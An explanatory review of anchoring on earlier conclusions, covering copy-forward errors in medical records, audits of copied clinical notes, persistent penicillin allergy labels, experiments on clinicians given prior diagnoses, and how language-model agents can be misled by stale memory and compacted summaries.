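# Anchoring on Earlier Conclusions in Medical Records, Long Documents and Agent Memory

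## How an earlier conclusion can mislead a later reader

Anchoring is the tendency to give an earlier value or conclusion more weight than its evidence warrants. Psychologists first described it in people making estimates, and patient-safety researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, where clinicians read earlier clinicians' judgements. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding tools, are now in a similar position when they read long documents, other models' notes and their own notes from earlier sessions. Much of that text consists of conclusions whose evidence is elsewhere.

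Even a two-letter abbreviation can mislead a later reader. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012), a case published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with new chest pain. His electronic record listed "PE" under past medical history, which the emergency physician took to mean pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. After the first tests ruled out a heart problem, the physician ordered a CT scan to look for a new clot. When the patient heard why, he said he had never had a PE or taken blood thinners. The physician went back through the record and found that the entry had been there for years and had even been added to the problem list, the summary of a patient's conditions. In the earliest version, nearly a decade old, "PE" stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted the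 letters in the wrong place, and other clinicians had then carried them forward.

The patient came to little harm. Hirschtick reports none, while Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, counts an unnecessary CT scan. Strikingly, nobody in the chain had ever diagnosed a clot, even wrongly.

"PE" was an inherited conclusion, a judgement that is already in the text a reader receives and that the reader did not reach from the evidence. Other examples are a stated root cause of a server outage and a rule such as "never restart this service". The "PE" entry passed from note to note through copy-forward, the practice of starting a new medical note from the text of an earlier one. Copy-forward is common wherever hospitals keep electronic records, because it saves typing and much of a patient's history stays the same between visits.

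An inherited conclusion can also begin as a sound judgement. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a 44-year-old man with headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels). His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, which Newman-Toker considers reasonable given what they knew. The man went home on steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and he felt better. Over the following months, the word "provisional" disappeared from the chart and the clinicians stopped thinking of the diagnosis that way, even though repeated MRIs showed the lesions growing. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling with language. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

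Clinicians call this process diagnostic momentum, meaning that a tentative diagnosis becomes an accepted one as it passes between clinicians, without new evidence. Anchoring, by contrast, happens within a single reader. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a 2025 guide to errors in clinical reasoning, lists under anchoring the vasculitis case, in which the team held to its first diagnosis while the scans contradicted it.

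Anchoring is closely related to confirmation bias, the selective search for evidence that supports a hypothesis. Martínez and Martínez (2026) distinguish the two in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. They describe anchoring as the weight a person gives to an early cue, and note that even an irrelevant number can produce it. Confirmation bias affects what the person looks for afterwards and how they interpret it. In a finished answer, both appear as a first impression that persists despite evidence against it, so a researcher has to observe the steps in between, such as which tests a doctor orders, to tell them apart.

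### Explicit labels and implicit framing

A triage note that opens with "Known heart failure" explicitly passes an earlier conclusion on to later readers. PSNet's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023) summarises a study in which emergency physicians tested breathless patients for pulmonary embolism less often, or later, when the triage note mentioned heart failure. Because the conclusion is written down, a reader can at least identify it, ask who wrote it, and strike it out.

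Framing, which is harder to identify, is wording or selection that favours one reading of the facts without changing them. For example, two notes might describe a breathless woman with swollen ankles who got off a twelve-hour flight yesterday. One opens with her ankles and mentions the flight only in the last line, under "social history". The other opens with the flight. Both are accurate and neither names a diagnosis, but the first steers a doctor towards heart failure and the second towards a clot. Single words can have a similar effect. Writing "she denies drinking" instead of "she does not drink" invites doubt. In a small experiment with clinicians, *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) found that a frame changed both whether they named a particular diagnosis and how early it came in their list.

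A note can mislead later readers by leaving out a finding as well as by stating something false, and the same note can do both. PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* describes a 38-year-old man in hospital after a motorcycle crash. On day 6 a radiologist saw a little blood or fluid beside the spinal cord in his neck, with no pressure on the cord. No progress note mentioned it. From day 5 to day 10 the doctors' notes repeated an identical examination, automatically carried over from the previous note, that included the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9 a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs. The next MRI, on day 13, showed a large pool of blood compressing the cord. Surgeons operated, but six months later he still had almost complete paralysis below the neck.

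A doctor who read only the progress notes would have read a false statement about his limbs and nothing to suggest that his spine needed monitoring. It is less clear whether those notes caused the delay. According to the commentary on the case, doctors often have trouble finding nursing notes, and the nurse's warning may have gone to the wrong team or to nobody.

### What a language model reads

A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an answer, including the user's question, any documents, earlier turns of the conversation and search results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares context to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, its flagship models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in context, or about three copies of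 *Moby-Dick*. A laboratory value and someone's guess about what it means both appear there as text.

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as search. Each file it opens and each command it runs adds to its context, which is lost when the session ends. Developers therefore give agents a memory, which is text that an agent stores and rereads in later steps or sessions. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, the programming agent Claude Code writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and the software loads them at the start of every conversation.

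Suppose an agent writes on Tuesday that "the tests fail because the database is misconfigured". On Thursday, a new session starts with that sentence in its context but none of the work that led to it. The sentence may have been a firm finding or a passing guess. If an engineer repaired the database on Wednesday, the sentence is now a stale memory, a stored statement that has been withdrawn or replaced in the current source record. To check it, Thursday's agent needs its provenance, the record of where it came from, such as a link from the memory to the log file behind it.

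The same difficulty arises within a single long session. When the context nears its limit, the software has the model summarise everything so far and replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this compaction. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) ran it on an agent that had read eight synthetic review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. The summary, about 2,800 tokens long, kept all three of the headline facts she checked for but none of three details from the articles' tables. She had picked table details she expected to be lost, so the result illustrates how compaction can lose details but does not measure how often it does. The standard instruction for these summaries is to record the state of the work, the next steps and "learnings", which are mostly conclusions.

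Qualifiers are especially likely to be lost when memory systems shorten text. Many of these systems keep whatever helps to reconstruct an answer later, and *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that none of these objectives has a term for how certain a statement was. The program can therefore cut a hedge in ordinary prose as if it were padding, turning "possibly vasculitis" into "vasculitis" in a single step, where the hospital took months. This argument is based on how the systems work and doesn't establish how many hedges they lose in practice.

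After compaction the agent has only the summary to reason from, unless it can fetch the sources again. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that quite different histories can shrink to the same summary, and the agent then cannot tell which one occurred. For example, "API X failed" could describe an online service that failed once during a network fault or one that failed twenty times in a row. *Belief Memory* (2026) uses the same entry to show how a stored conclusion can prevent its own correction. An agent that reads the entry becomes less likely to call the service again, and so less likely to make the one observation that could prove the entry wrong. This is closer to what Martínez and Martínez call confirmation bias than to anchoring, because the problem is that the agent doesn't test the conclusion.

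*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced failures of this kind in 35 unsuccessful agent runs. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary, and two independent rounds of annotation agreed on every run. The agents could not tell which entries the environment had established and which the summarising model had only inferred. The count does not show how often summaries mislead, because it covers only failed runs and agents in successful runs presumably follow their summaries too.

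Keeping an agent's whole history can also mislead it. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, varied how much of its past tool output an agent could still read word for word. Agents scored 13.66 points higher with a long but limited stretch than with heavy compression, which often separated numbers from their provenance. They also scored 5.27 points higher with the limited stretch than with the full history, where rejected hypotheses and superseded figures stayed beside the current ones and re-entered later calculations.

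Someone could also mislead a model by planting a false note for it to read, but none of the errors above involved an attacker.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Relying on an earlier conclusion is often right. The cardiologist who wrote "heart failure" may have examined the patient and seen an echocardiogram that the emergency physician does not have. The agent that wrote "the tests fail because of the database" may have spent an hour finding the cause. Hospitals and software teams do not have time to redo all earlier work. The PSNet commentary accepts copied examination text for a stable patient, provided the doctor reviews it before signing. Early information can also improve a judgement. Martínez and Martínez note that clinicians estimate probabilities better when they start from a well-founded base rate, the share of similar patients who have the disease.

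How far, then, should a note move its reader? Bayes' theorem gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after reading the note = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a note appears for patients who have the disease than for patients who do not. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that 10% of patients like this one have heart failure, and that "known heart failure" appears in the records of 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who do not. The initial odds are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. A doctor who raises their estimate from 10% to 31% after reading the note has weighted it correctly.

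Now let the same sentence appear in five notes. A reader who takes them for five independent opinions will multiply by 4 five times.

| Notes counted as independent | Odds of heart failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| 4 | 256 to 9 | 97% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

The multiplication is valid only if each note adds new evidence. A clinician who copies the line without checking it would copy it whether or not the patient had heart failure. The likelihood ratio of such a copy is 1, so the probability stays at 31% no matter how many copies there are.

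Real copying often falls in between, because some clinicians check what they copy. If they keep 95% of true entries and 80% of false ones, each reviewed copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and an original entry with four such copies has about a 47% probability of being true. This is why Hirschtick approves of a copied history that carries a dated line confirming that the doctor checked it again with the patient that day.

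Double counting also weakens the effect of later evidence. Suppose a test now points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter. The reader at 31% goes back to 10%, but the reader at 99% drops only to 97% and will probably dismiss the test as a fluke. Hirschtick had a similar worry about the man with "PE". The physician corrected the record, but by then it contained many entries listing the embolism and only one correction, and a later doctor might go with the majority. Yet the first entry had turned out to mean "physical examination", so neither it nor its copies were evidence of a clot.

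The vasculitis case shows a different error, in which one piece of evidence gets too much weight. The patient improved on steroids, and his doctors apparently took that as support for their diagnosis. But steroids also relieve the symptoms of brain tumours with swelling around them, as Newman-Toker points out, so the improvement did little to show which disease he had.

On this account, anchoring is deferring to an earlier note more than the note justifies. With a single note of this quality, a reader who ends at 31% has deferred sensibly, one who ends at 60% is anchored by 29 percentage points, and one who stays at 10% has ignored useful information. Agreement with an earlier note therefore does not prove anchoring, in a doctor or in a model, because a perfect reasoner who saw the note would also agree with it more often than someone who never saw it.

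Experiments on anchoring usually use a paired test, which compares a model's answers to two versions of a text that differ only in the inherited conclusion or the framing. If the answers differ, the wording affected them, but to call the effect anchoring, the researcher also has to know how much the wording should have mattered. The researcher can control this, for instance, by using a label with no bearing on the question or by including evidence that clearly overrules the inherited conclusion. The propagation rate, which is the share of cases in which a planted claim appears in the output only because it was planted, calls for the same caution, because a model that cannot check a plausible claim may be right to repeat it.

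## Audits of copied text in medical records

Researchers have audited finished notes to measure how much of the record is copied and how many of the copies are wrong. How often copied notes can mislead clinicians depends on both.

### How much text clinicians copy

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) is one of the largest audits. It covers every note that staff at Penn Medicine, a US health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020, more than 104 million notes on nearly two million people. A program checked every run of ten consecutive words and marked it as duplicate if the same run had already appeared in that patient's record. It marked 50.1% of the 33 billion words. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020, though part of the rise may be due to a change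 in the hospitals' record software during those years.

By this count, 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a note by a different author. The true share could be higher because the program credited each duplicate to the most recent note that contained it, so a doctor who copied a colleague's paragraph on Monday and again on Tuesday counted on Tuesday as copying from herself. It could also be lower, since two doctors who use the same template will produce matching text without copying from each other.

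The method cannot detect paraphrase. If a doctor reads "probable vasculitis" and writes "vasculitis" in a sentence of her own, the program counts her words as new.

Record software can log where text comes from, which reduces guesswork. Researchers at the University of California San Francisco used a feature of Epic, a common record system, that tracks whether each character was typed, copied or imported. They examined 23,630 progress notes written by 460 hospital doctors and medical students between January and August 2016. In a typical note, according to MedCity News, only 18% of the text was typed, while 46% was copied and 36% imported. The team's conference abstract, *How original characterizing the source of text in progress notes*, gives slightly different early figures (50% copied and 33% imported) and explains the categories. Imported text comes from templates or from data such as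 laboratory values. Copied text comes from the author's previous note or from another source, such as a scan report, so the 46% includes test results as well as judgements.

Epic therefore had a record of where every character in these notes came from, but hid it by default. Unless a doctor turned the display on, a sentence a colleague had typed that morning looked the same as one pasted from last week's note.

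Clinicians sometimes check the text they copy. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 publications and found mixed evidence on how often they do. In a small chart review, clinicians had substantially edited nearly 90% of copied notes and carried only 6 of 372 forward unchanged. But in a survey of 143 trainee dermatologists, 83% said they had copied a previous author's account of a patient's history without confirming it.

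### Errors in copied intensive care notes

Measuring how much copied text is wrong requires comparing it with the tests and orders it describes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, made this comparison for the medical intensive care unit of a teaching hospital in Oregon.

They began with Epic's logs for 60,127 progress notes from 2017 to 2022. Residents, the doctors in training who write most of the unit's documentation, copied 42% of their text in 2017 and 56% in 2022. The share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Their notes grew 21% longer, and their median note over the whole period was about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Senior doctors wrote much shorter notes, and the share they copied did not change.

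The team then drew 180 resident notes at random from 2022, fifteen from each month, and dropped seven because the patient had left the unit that day. In the remaining 173, one reviewer highlighted the copied text, masked everything else, and compared the copied statements with radiology reports, laboratory results, medication records, specialists' recommendations and signed orders. The reviewer counted an error if a statement disagreed with those sources as they stood in the 24 hours before the resident finished the note.

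The 173 notes contained 521 errors, about three per note, and 149 of the notes (86%) had at least one. Grattan and colleagues sorted the errors into three types.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out something that happened | The patient has an order for ampicillin every four hours, but the plan does not mention it | 320 |
| Commission | The note states something different from what happened | The note says "holding quetiapine", but the patient is still receiving it | 143 |
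| Time | The note describes a situation that has since changed | The note reports better oxygen levels and a plan to stop dobutamine, but the levels have fallen and the patient is back on the drug | 58 |

Omissions make up most of the errors behind the 86% figure, and the method may overcount them. A drug missing from the copied part of a plan could appear in a sentence the resident typed, which the reviewer had masked. The team did not study whether the errors mattered clinically, and 86 of the errors were in a routine safety checklist. The reviewer must also have missed some errors, because there was nothing to check a patient's own account of their symptoms against.

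For inherited conclusions, the audit's bigger limitation is that it could catch an outdated treatment plan much more easily than a mistaken diagnosis. Most of the errors (450) were in the "assessment and plan", the part of a note where doctors write their diagnoses and treatment decisions. But the reviewer checked that section against orders and results. If doctors had wrongly diagnosed pneumonia and ordered antibiotics for it, the note would match the orders and the reviewer would find no error.

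The audit also does not show that copying makes notes less accurate, because the reviewer did not check typed text and there is no error rate to compare with. The total number of errors did not rise with the length of the note. Only time errors rose with the share of copied text, and the relationship was weak (ρ = 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Even that might be partly because a note with more copied text gives the reviewer more statements to check.

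Copy-forward can be expected to produce time errors, because a sentence that was true on Monday can be false by Wednesday. These errors were slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital (ρ = 0.15). But the boundary between the categories is unclear. In one note, the resident had copied "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day. The team classed this as an error of commission, but it could equally be a time error, a true statement that had gone out of date. The correlation depends on how such cases are sorted, and because only one reviewer sorted them, the consistency of the sorting is unknown.

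In 79 of the 173 notes (46%), some of the text came from another author, and in 18 notes the entire physical examination came from another author. A reader would naturally assume that the examination in a signed note was the signer's own, and so treat it as an independent check on earlier doctors' findings.

### From copied text to missed diagnoses

Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications, only two of which linked copying to patient outcomes. In one, patients with diabetes reached their blood sugar targets sooner when doctors wrote distinct notes about lifestyle counselling, but copied notes had no such association. This may be because copied notes often recorded no new conversation.

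The other study is the source of a widely quoted figure, that copying contributed to 2.6% of diagnostic errors. Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, searched 212,165 visits at two US health systems from 2006 and 2007. A program picked out patients who had an unplanned hospital admission or came back for care within 14 days. Physicians reviewed all the records that the program picked out, along with a random sample of other visits for comparison, and confirmed 190 errors. In each, the first clinician already had enough information to make the right diagnosis or to order the test that would have revealed it. The 2.6% comes from two further steps:

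- In 7.4% of the 190 cases, or 14, the clinician had pasted earlier notes into the new one.
- In 35.7% of those 14 cases, or 5, a copying mistake contributed to the error.

Five out of 190 is 2.6%, but with so few cases, chance alone would allow a true share of about 1% to 6%. The study does not describe the five mistakes, so some may have been unrelated to an inherited diagnosis. Its search also mostly found patients who returned within two weeks, which made it poorly suited to detecting wrong diagnoses that cause harm slowly.

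The same reviewers judged that clinicians had failed to review earlier documentation in 29 cases (15.3%). In this sample, failing to review old notes contributed to missed diagnoses almost six times as often as copying them badly.

An essay on AHRQ PSNet misreports the figure. It says experts attributed "more than 35%" of the 190 errors to copying and pasting, which would be at least 67 cases. The actual number in the study was five, or 35.7% of the 14 cases with pasted notes.

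Case reports can trace how a single copied statement led to harm, but not how often this happens. Tsou and colleagues describe a chemotherapy patient with a previous lung clot, whose admission note called for heparin to prevent another, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to a different service, doctors copied the line about heparin for five days, presumably believing that the patient was getting the drug. The patient had a new clot shortly after going home. In another case, the first note on a feverish infant recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the child had recently travelled to a country where the disease is common. Staff copied that statement through two weeks of visits, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis.

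### Wrong labels that last for years

Penicillin allergy is a better conclusion to follow through many records because the allergy list is separate from the notes, each entry has a date, and doctors can test whether the patient is allergic. Most people with the label turn out not to be. Often a small child gets a rash while taking an antibiotic and somebody records an allergy, though a virus may have caused the rash.

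*Factors Associated With Penicillin Allergy Labels in Electronic Health Records of Children* (Taylor, Joerger and colleagues, 2022) followed 334,465 children from birth for up to ten years at 90 clinics in two US health systems. Of these, 18,015 acquired a penicillin allergy label, at a median age of 1.3 years. Clinicians later removed only 12.5% of the labels. For 1,423 of the labelled children, the health systems had no record of ever prescribing a penicillin, though another provider might have done so.

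Nobody tested the whole group, so the number of wrong labels is an estimate. In earlier studies, more than 95% of labelled children who had a skin test or took a supervised dose did not have the immediate type of allergy. From this, Taylor and colleagues estimated that more than 16,000 children had inaccurate labels. Doctors may be more likely to test children whose labels they already doubt, which would make the estimate too high, but it would have to be very far off for most of the labels to be right.

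A label can also be correct at first and become wrong later. Alteneiji, Al-Shamsi and Almarzooqi (2026), in *Penicillin allergy documentation in the UAE*, cite evidence that about 80% of people with the immediate type of allergy lose it within ten years. In the records they studied from two hospitals, covering 2015 to 2025, clinicians removed labels more than five years old less often than newer ones. Clinicians may trust a label more as it gets older. It is equally possible that they had already removed the easy cases, leaving the labels they had good reason to keep.

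About three quarters of the penicillin entries did not specify a reaction, and 88% gave no severity. Without details such as "rash, age 2", a later doctor has little basis for judging whether the label is right, and may sensibly choose another antibiotic because ignoring a true allergy could be dangerous. The persistence of these labels therefore does not prove that each doctor who follows them is anchoring. Over many such decisions, though, patients receive broader antibiotics than they need.

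A penicillin allergy label can stay in a patient's record, or return to it, after a negative test. In *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care*, a 2026 study, 84 of the 87 patients who completed testing were not allergic. Some others lost their labels on the basis of their history alone, including people whom an outside clinic had tested long before without anyone updating the record. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a review from the same year, describes 88 patients whom researchers followed for twelve months after doctors removed their labels. Fifteen (17%) wrongly acquired the label again, even though their clinicians shared one record system. Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022), in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled*, note that there is little data on how or why this happens. Old letters, other databases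 and the patients' own memories could all reintroduce the label.

### Why clinicians keep copying

Banning copy and paste to prevent these errors would remove a tool that some users consider necessary. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one academic centre. All of them said that copying can put errors into notes, but they used it anyway. One called it "a survival mechanism", and several called it a "necessary evil".

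The main reason for copying was to save time. Interviewees described pressure to see more patients, while insurers and regulators required long notes for each one. They also thought copying benefited patients. It keeps a complicated history in view when a new team takes over, and pasting a radiology report preserves the radiologist's exact words, whereas retyping could introduce mistakes.

One doctor reported copying more on busy days. Grattan and colleagues tested this with residents' logs and found almost no correlation between the number of notes a resident wrote that day and the share of copied text (ρ = 0.07). Residents may copy heavily however busy they are. The interviews can't show whether this is true, because they included only two residents or fellows, and all the participants had volunteered.

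Corby and colleagues consider a ban on copying unworkable, partly because clinicians depend on it and partly because the function is built into the computer's operating system. They acknowledge that restrictions elsewhere affected hospital readmissions, and Grattan and colleagues describe that effect as a reduction, so there is some support for limits. Steinkamp and colleagues object that a doctor who can't bring old information into today's note must leave it scattered across earlier ones, where a busy colleague may never find it. This is a serious drawback, since missed documentation was a more frequent problem than bad copying in the primary care study. Many of the interviewees preferred software that would mark copied text and name its author, and some hoped that AI systems that draft notes from the consultation would reduce the need to copy.

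### Errors on the page and errors in the reader's mind

Clinicians do not believe everything they read in a chart. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) spent about 100 hours observing surgical teams at a US teaching hospital. One surgeon told them he had read in a note that he had closed a wound with staples, which he knew was wrong. He recognised the line as a leftover from another note, but he had no time to correct it and did not tell the note's author. Other surgeons routinely fixed such mistakes. A nurse practitioner said, "I know that nobody is going to read my note fully."

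Clinicians sometimes believe copied text that is out of date. Tsou and colleagues report that a physician began a conversation with a comatose patient's family by saying that the patient had recently had surgery. The operation had been more than five weeks earlier, but every daily note since then had described the patient as two days past surgery. The family lost trust in the physician, who could not regain it.

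An audit would count the false statements about the staples and the surgery equally, although the surgeon dismissed the first and the physician repeated the second to a family. The finished notes don't show whether a clinician dismissed a false statement or repeated it. To learn whether an earlier label changes a decision, researchers have to observe what clinicians do after reading it.

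## Studies of clinicians who read an earlier label

### "Heart failure" in the triage note

The study of breathless patients that PSNet summarised, by Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), examined 108,019 emergency visits between 2011 and 2018 at 104 facilities of the US Veterans Affairs health system. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath. Before a doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse typed a brief reason for the visit. This was usually something like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1% of visits it also named heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF".

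Worsening heart failure is an obvious explanation for breathlessness in these patients, but a pulmonary embolism can cause it too. Ly and colleagues compared what doctors did for patients with and without the label. They adjusted for age, heart rate, oxygen level, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, the severity of the heart failure and several other differences. They also compared labelled and unlabelled patients seen by the same doctor, so a group of doctors who rarely order tests could not have produced the result.

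| Adjusted outcome | Label names heart failure | Label does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Doctor ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

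The lower testing rate is evidence of anchoring only because the two groups had about the same rate of clots over 30 days (last row). If nurses had written "CHF" for patients who really were less likely to have a clot, doctors would have been right to test them less, but fewer of the labelled patients should then have turned out to have clots. As evidence about clots, the label had a likelihood ratio of roughly 1, yet doctors tested about a third less often when it was there.

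The confidence interval for that comparison allows for a clot rate among labelled patients from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 points higher. At the low end, labelled patients would have had about a fifth fewer clots, which would justify some of the drop in testing. The method also treats every clot found within 30 days as already present at the visit. Labelled patients had more severe heart failure. If more of them developed new clots after the visit, for instance during a hospital stay, those clots could hide a lower rate at the visit itself.

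The evidence that labelled patients were diagnosed later comes from very few patients. Before adjustment, 43 labelled patients had an embolism diagnosed within 30 days, only 2 of them in the emergency department. Among unlabelled patients, the emergency department diagnosed 231 of 1,081, or 21%. At that rate, it would have diagnosed about 9 of the 43 labelled patients. The difference of 7 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to give a good estimate of how often the label delays a diagnosis. Ly and colleagues expect anchoring to explain only a small part of delayed diagnosis, and they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

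They also concede that something other than the label may have influenced the doctors. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may be relying on the patient's account rather than the note. Doctors may also have noticed signs that were missing from the database. It included only four of the seven items in the Wells score, a common checklist for embolism risk, and did not record symptoms such as coughing up blood. Labelled patients looked less like embolism patients on the signs it did include. For example, 14% had a fast heart rate, compared with 21% of the others. The nurse may also have known that a patient often came in with heart failure flare-ups.

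The 30-day result partly addresses this, because labelled patients should have had fewer clots if hidden signs or the nurse's knowledge had correctly pointed away from a clot. But the result cannot show that the written label influenced the doctors. Swelling in both legs, for instance, could lead a doctor to suspect heart failure whatever the nurse typed. The study is therefore better evidence that doctors tested these patients less than their risk warranted than that the triage label was the reason.

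It also concerns a true label, since every patient in the sample had heart failure. The label was misleading only in suggesting that heart failure explained that day's symptoms. This makes it closer to framing than to a wrong diagnosis like the "PE" that meant "physical examination".

Aberegg and Graham objected that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers rather than diagnoses. In one such experiment, 191 physicians in Iowa estimated the chance that a hypothetical patient had a pulmonary embolism. Their estimates were 23% after a low, irrelevant number and 53% after a high one, though their choice of treatment did not differ. Ly and Song (2023) accepted the objection in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* and agreed that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful. They wrote as if none existed, although researchers had already run some.

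### A diagnosis from another doctor

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, used a mannequin that breathes and has a pulse, with a doctor in another room voicing its answers to questions. The mannequin represented a 49-year-old accountant having a heart attack. The patient said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and the doctor had told him to go to hospital urgently. The researchers varied only the reason he gave for this advice, randomly assigning participants to hear that the family doctor suspected a heart attack, suspected a pulmonary embolism, or simply considered it an emergency.

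Participants had four minutes to assess the patient. Those who heard the wrong diagnosis had five, to give them time to check it.

| Participants who diagnosed the heart attack | No diagnosis given | Correct diagnosis given | Wrong diagnosis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (156) | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| Physicians (44) | 95% | Not tested | 65% |

Among participants who heard the wrong diagnosis, 60% of the students and 26% of the physicians gave embolism as their own conclusion.

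Some deference was reasonable, since a family doctor's opinion is evidence, but the students could have found a lot of evidence against it by asking questions. The pain was pressing and spread to the patient's left elbow and neck, and he had no cough, swollen leg or recent travel. The students typically asked only one question relevant to embolism. Those who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to reach the right diagnosis. Knowing about these symptoms doesn't seem to explain who asked, because students who had listed them in an earlier questionnaire were no more likely to ask about them. Many of the students apparently went wrong because they never looked for the contrary evidence, rather than because they misjudged it.

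The wrong diagnosis also affected treatment. Only 21% of these physicians gave nitroglycerin, a heart drug, compared with 76% of those who had heard no diagnosis. Still, 21 of the 23 misinformed physicians, but only 54% of the misinformed students, either named the heart attack or ordered a full ECG, which would very probably have revealed it. The physicians' part of the trial stopped early, with 44 of about 80 planned participants, because the difference in diagnoses had already passed a preset threshold. Trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

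In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) found that a written suggestion had a much weaker effect on medical interns in Rotterdam. Each intern read six fictional referral letters. Two gave only a complaint, such as "painful leg", two added the correct diagnosis, and two added a plausible but wrong one. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored an average of 0.46 out of 1 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The suggestions did narrow the interns' thinking. When later asked for alternative diagnoses, the interns listed an average of 1.85 without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one.

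The interns resisted a wrong suggestion, while Meyer's students did not. Staal and colleagues propose that inexperienced doctors reason more deliberately and so are more alert to conflicting information. That is hard to reconcile with Meyer's results, in which the students were less experienced than the physicians and far more easily misled. A more likely reason is that the interns read letters containing all the findings, whereas participants in Meyer's simulation had to ask for them. The interns also got only about half the cases right without any suggestion, so a wrong one had less room to lower their accuracy. Staal's experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect on Meyer's students.

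An earlier diagnosis can still sway a reader who has all the evidence in view. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied specialists who diagnose skin disease under a microscope and often give second opinions. According to The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, 149 of them each diagnosed 18 biopsies, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. A year later they diagnosed the same slides again, and this time some of them also saw an earlier diagnosis. Three experts had separately agreed on a reference diagnosis for each slide.

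The dermatopathologists gave milder diagnoses after seeing a milder earlier opinion and more severe ones after seeing a more severe opinion. Earlier opinions also led some of them to replace a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the results were similar for those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

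These slides can be hard to interpret, which may partly explain the contrast with the referral letters. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, which reviews similar research in forensic science, names ambiguity and expertise as the two key elements in whether biasing information changes a decision. The medical evidence on expertise is mixed. Meyer's physicians resisted the wrong diagnosis better than the students did. But in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians, scenarios that included a value from a previous assessment. The participants anchored on that value, and the size of the effect did not vary significantly with their training.

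Suggested diagnoses can also make doctors more accurate. In a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, found that family doctors did better when they received suggestions before they began testing ideas of their own. These suggestions were diagnoses to consider, not conclusions a colleague had already reached. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, studied how such suggestions help and found no clear or consistent effect on physicians' reasoning. The physicians' confidence mattered much more, as those who felt sure of their first diagnosis looked for less information, interpreted it in a more biased way and changed their minds less often.

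### Notes that differ in framing

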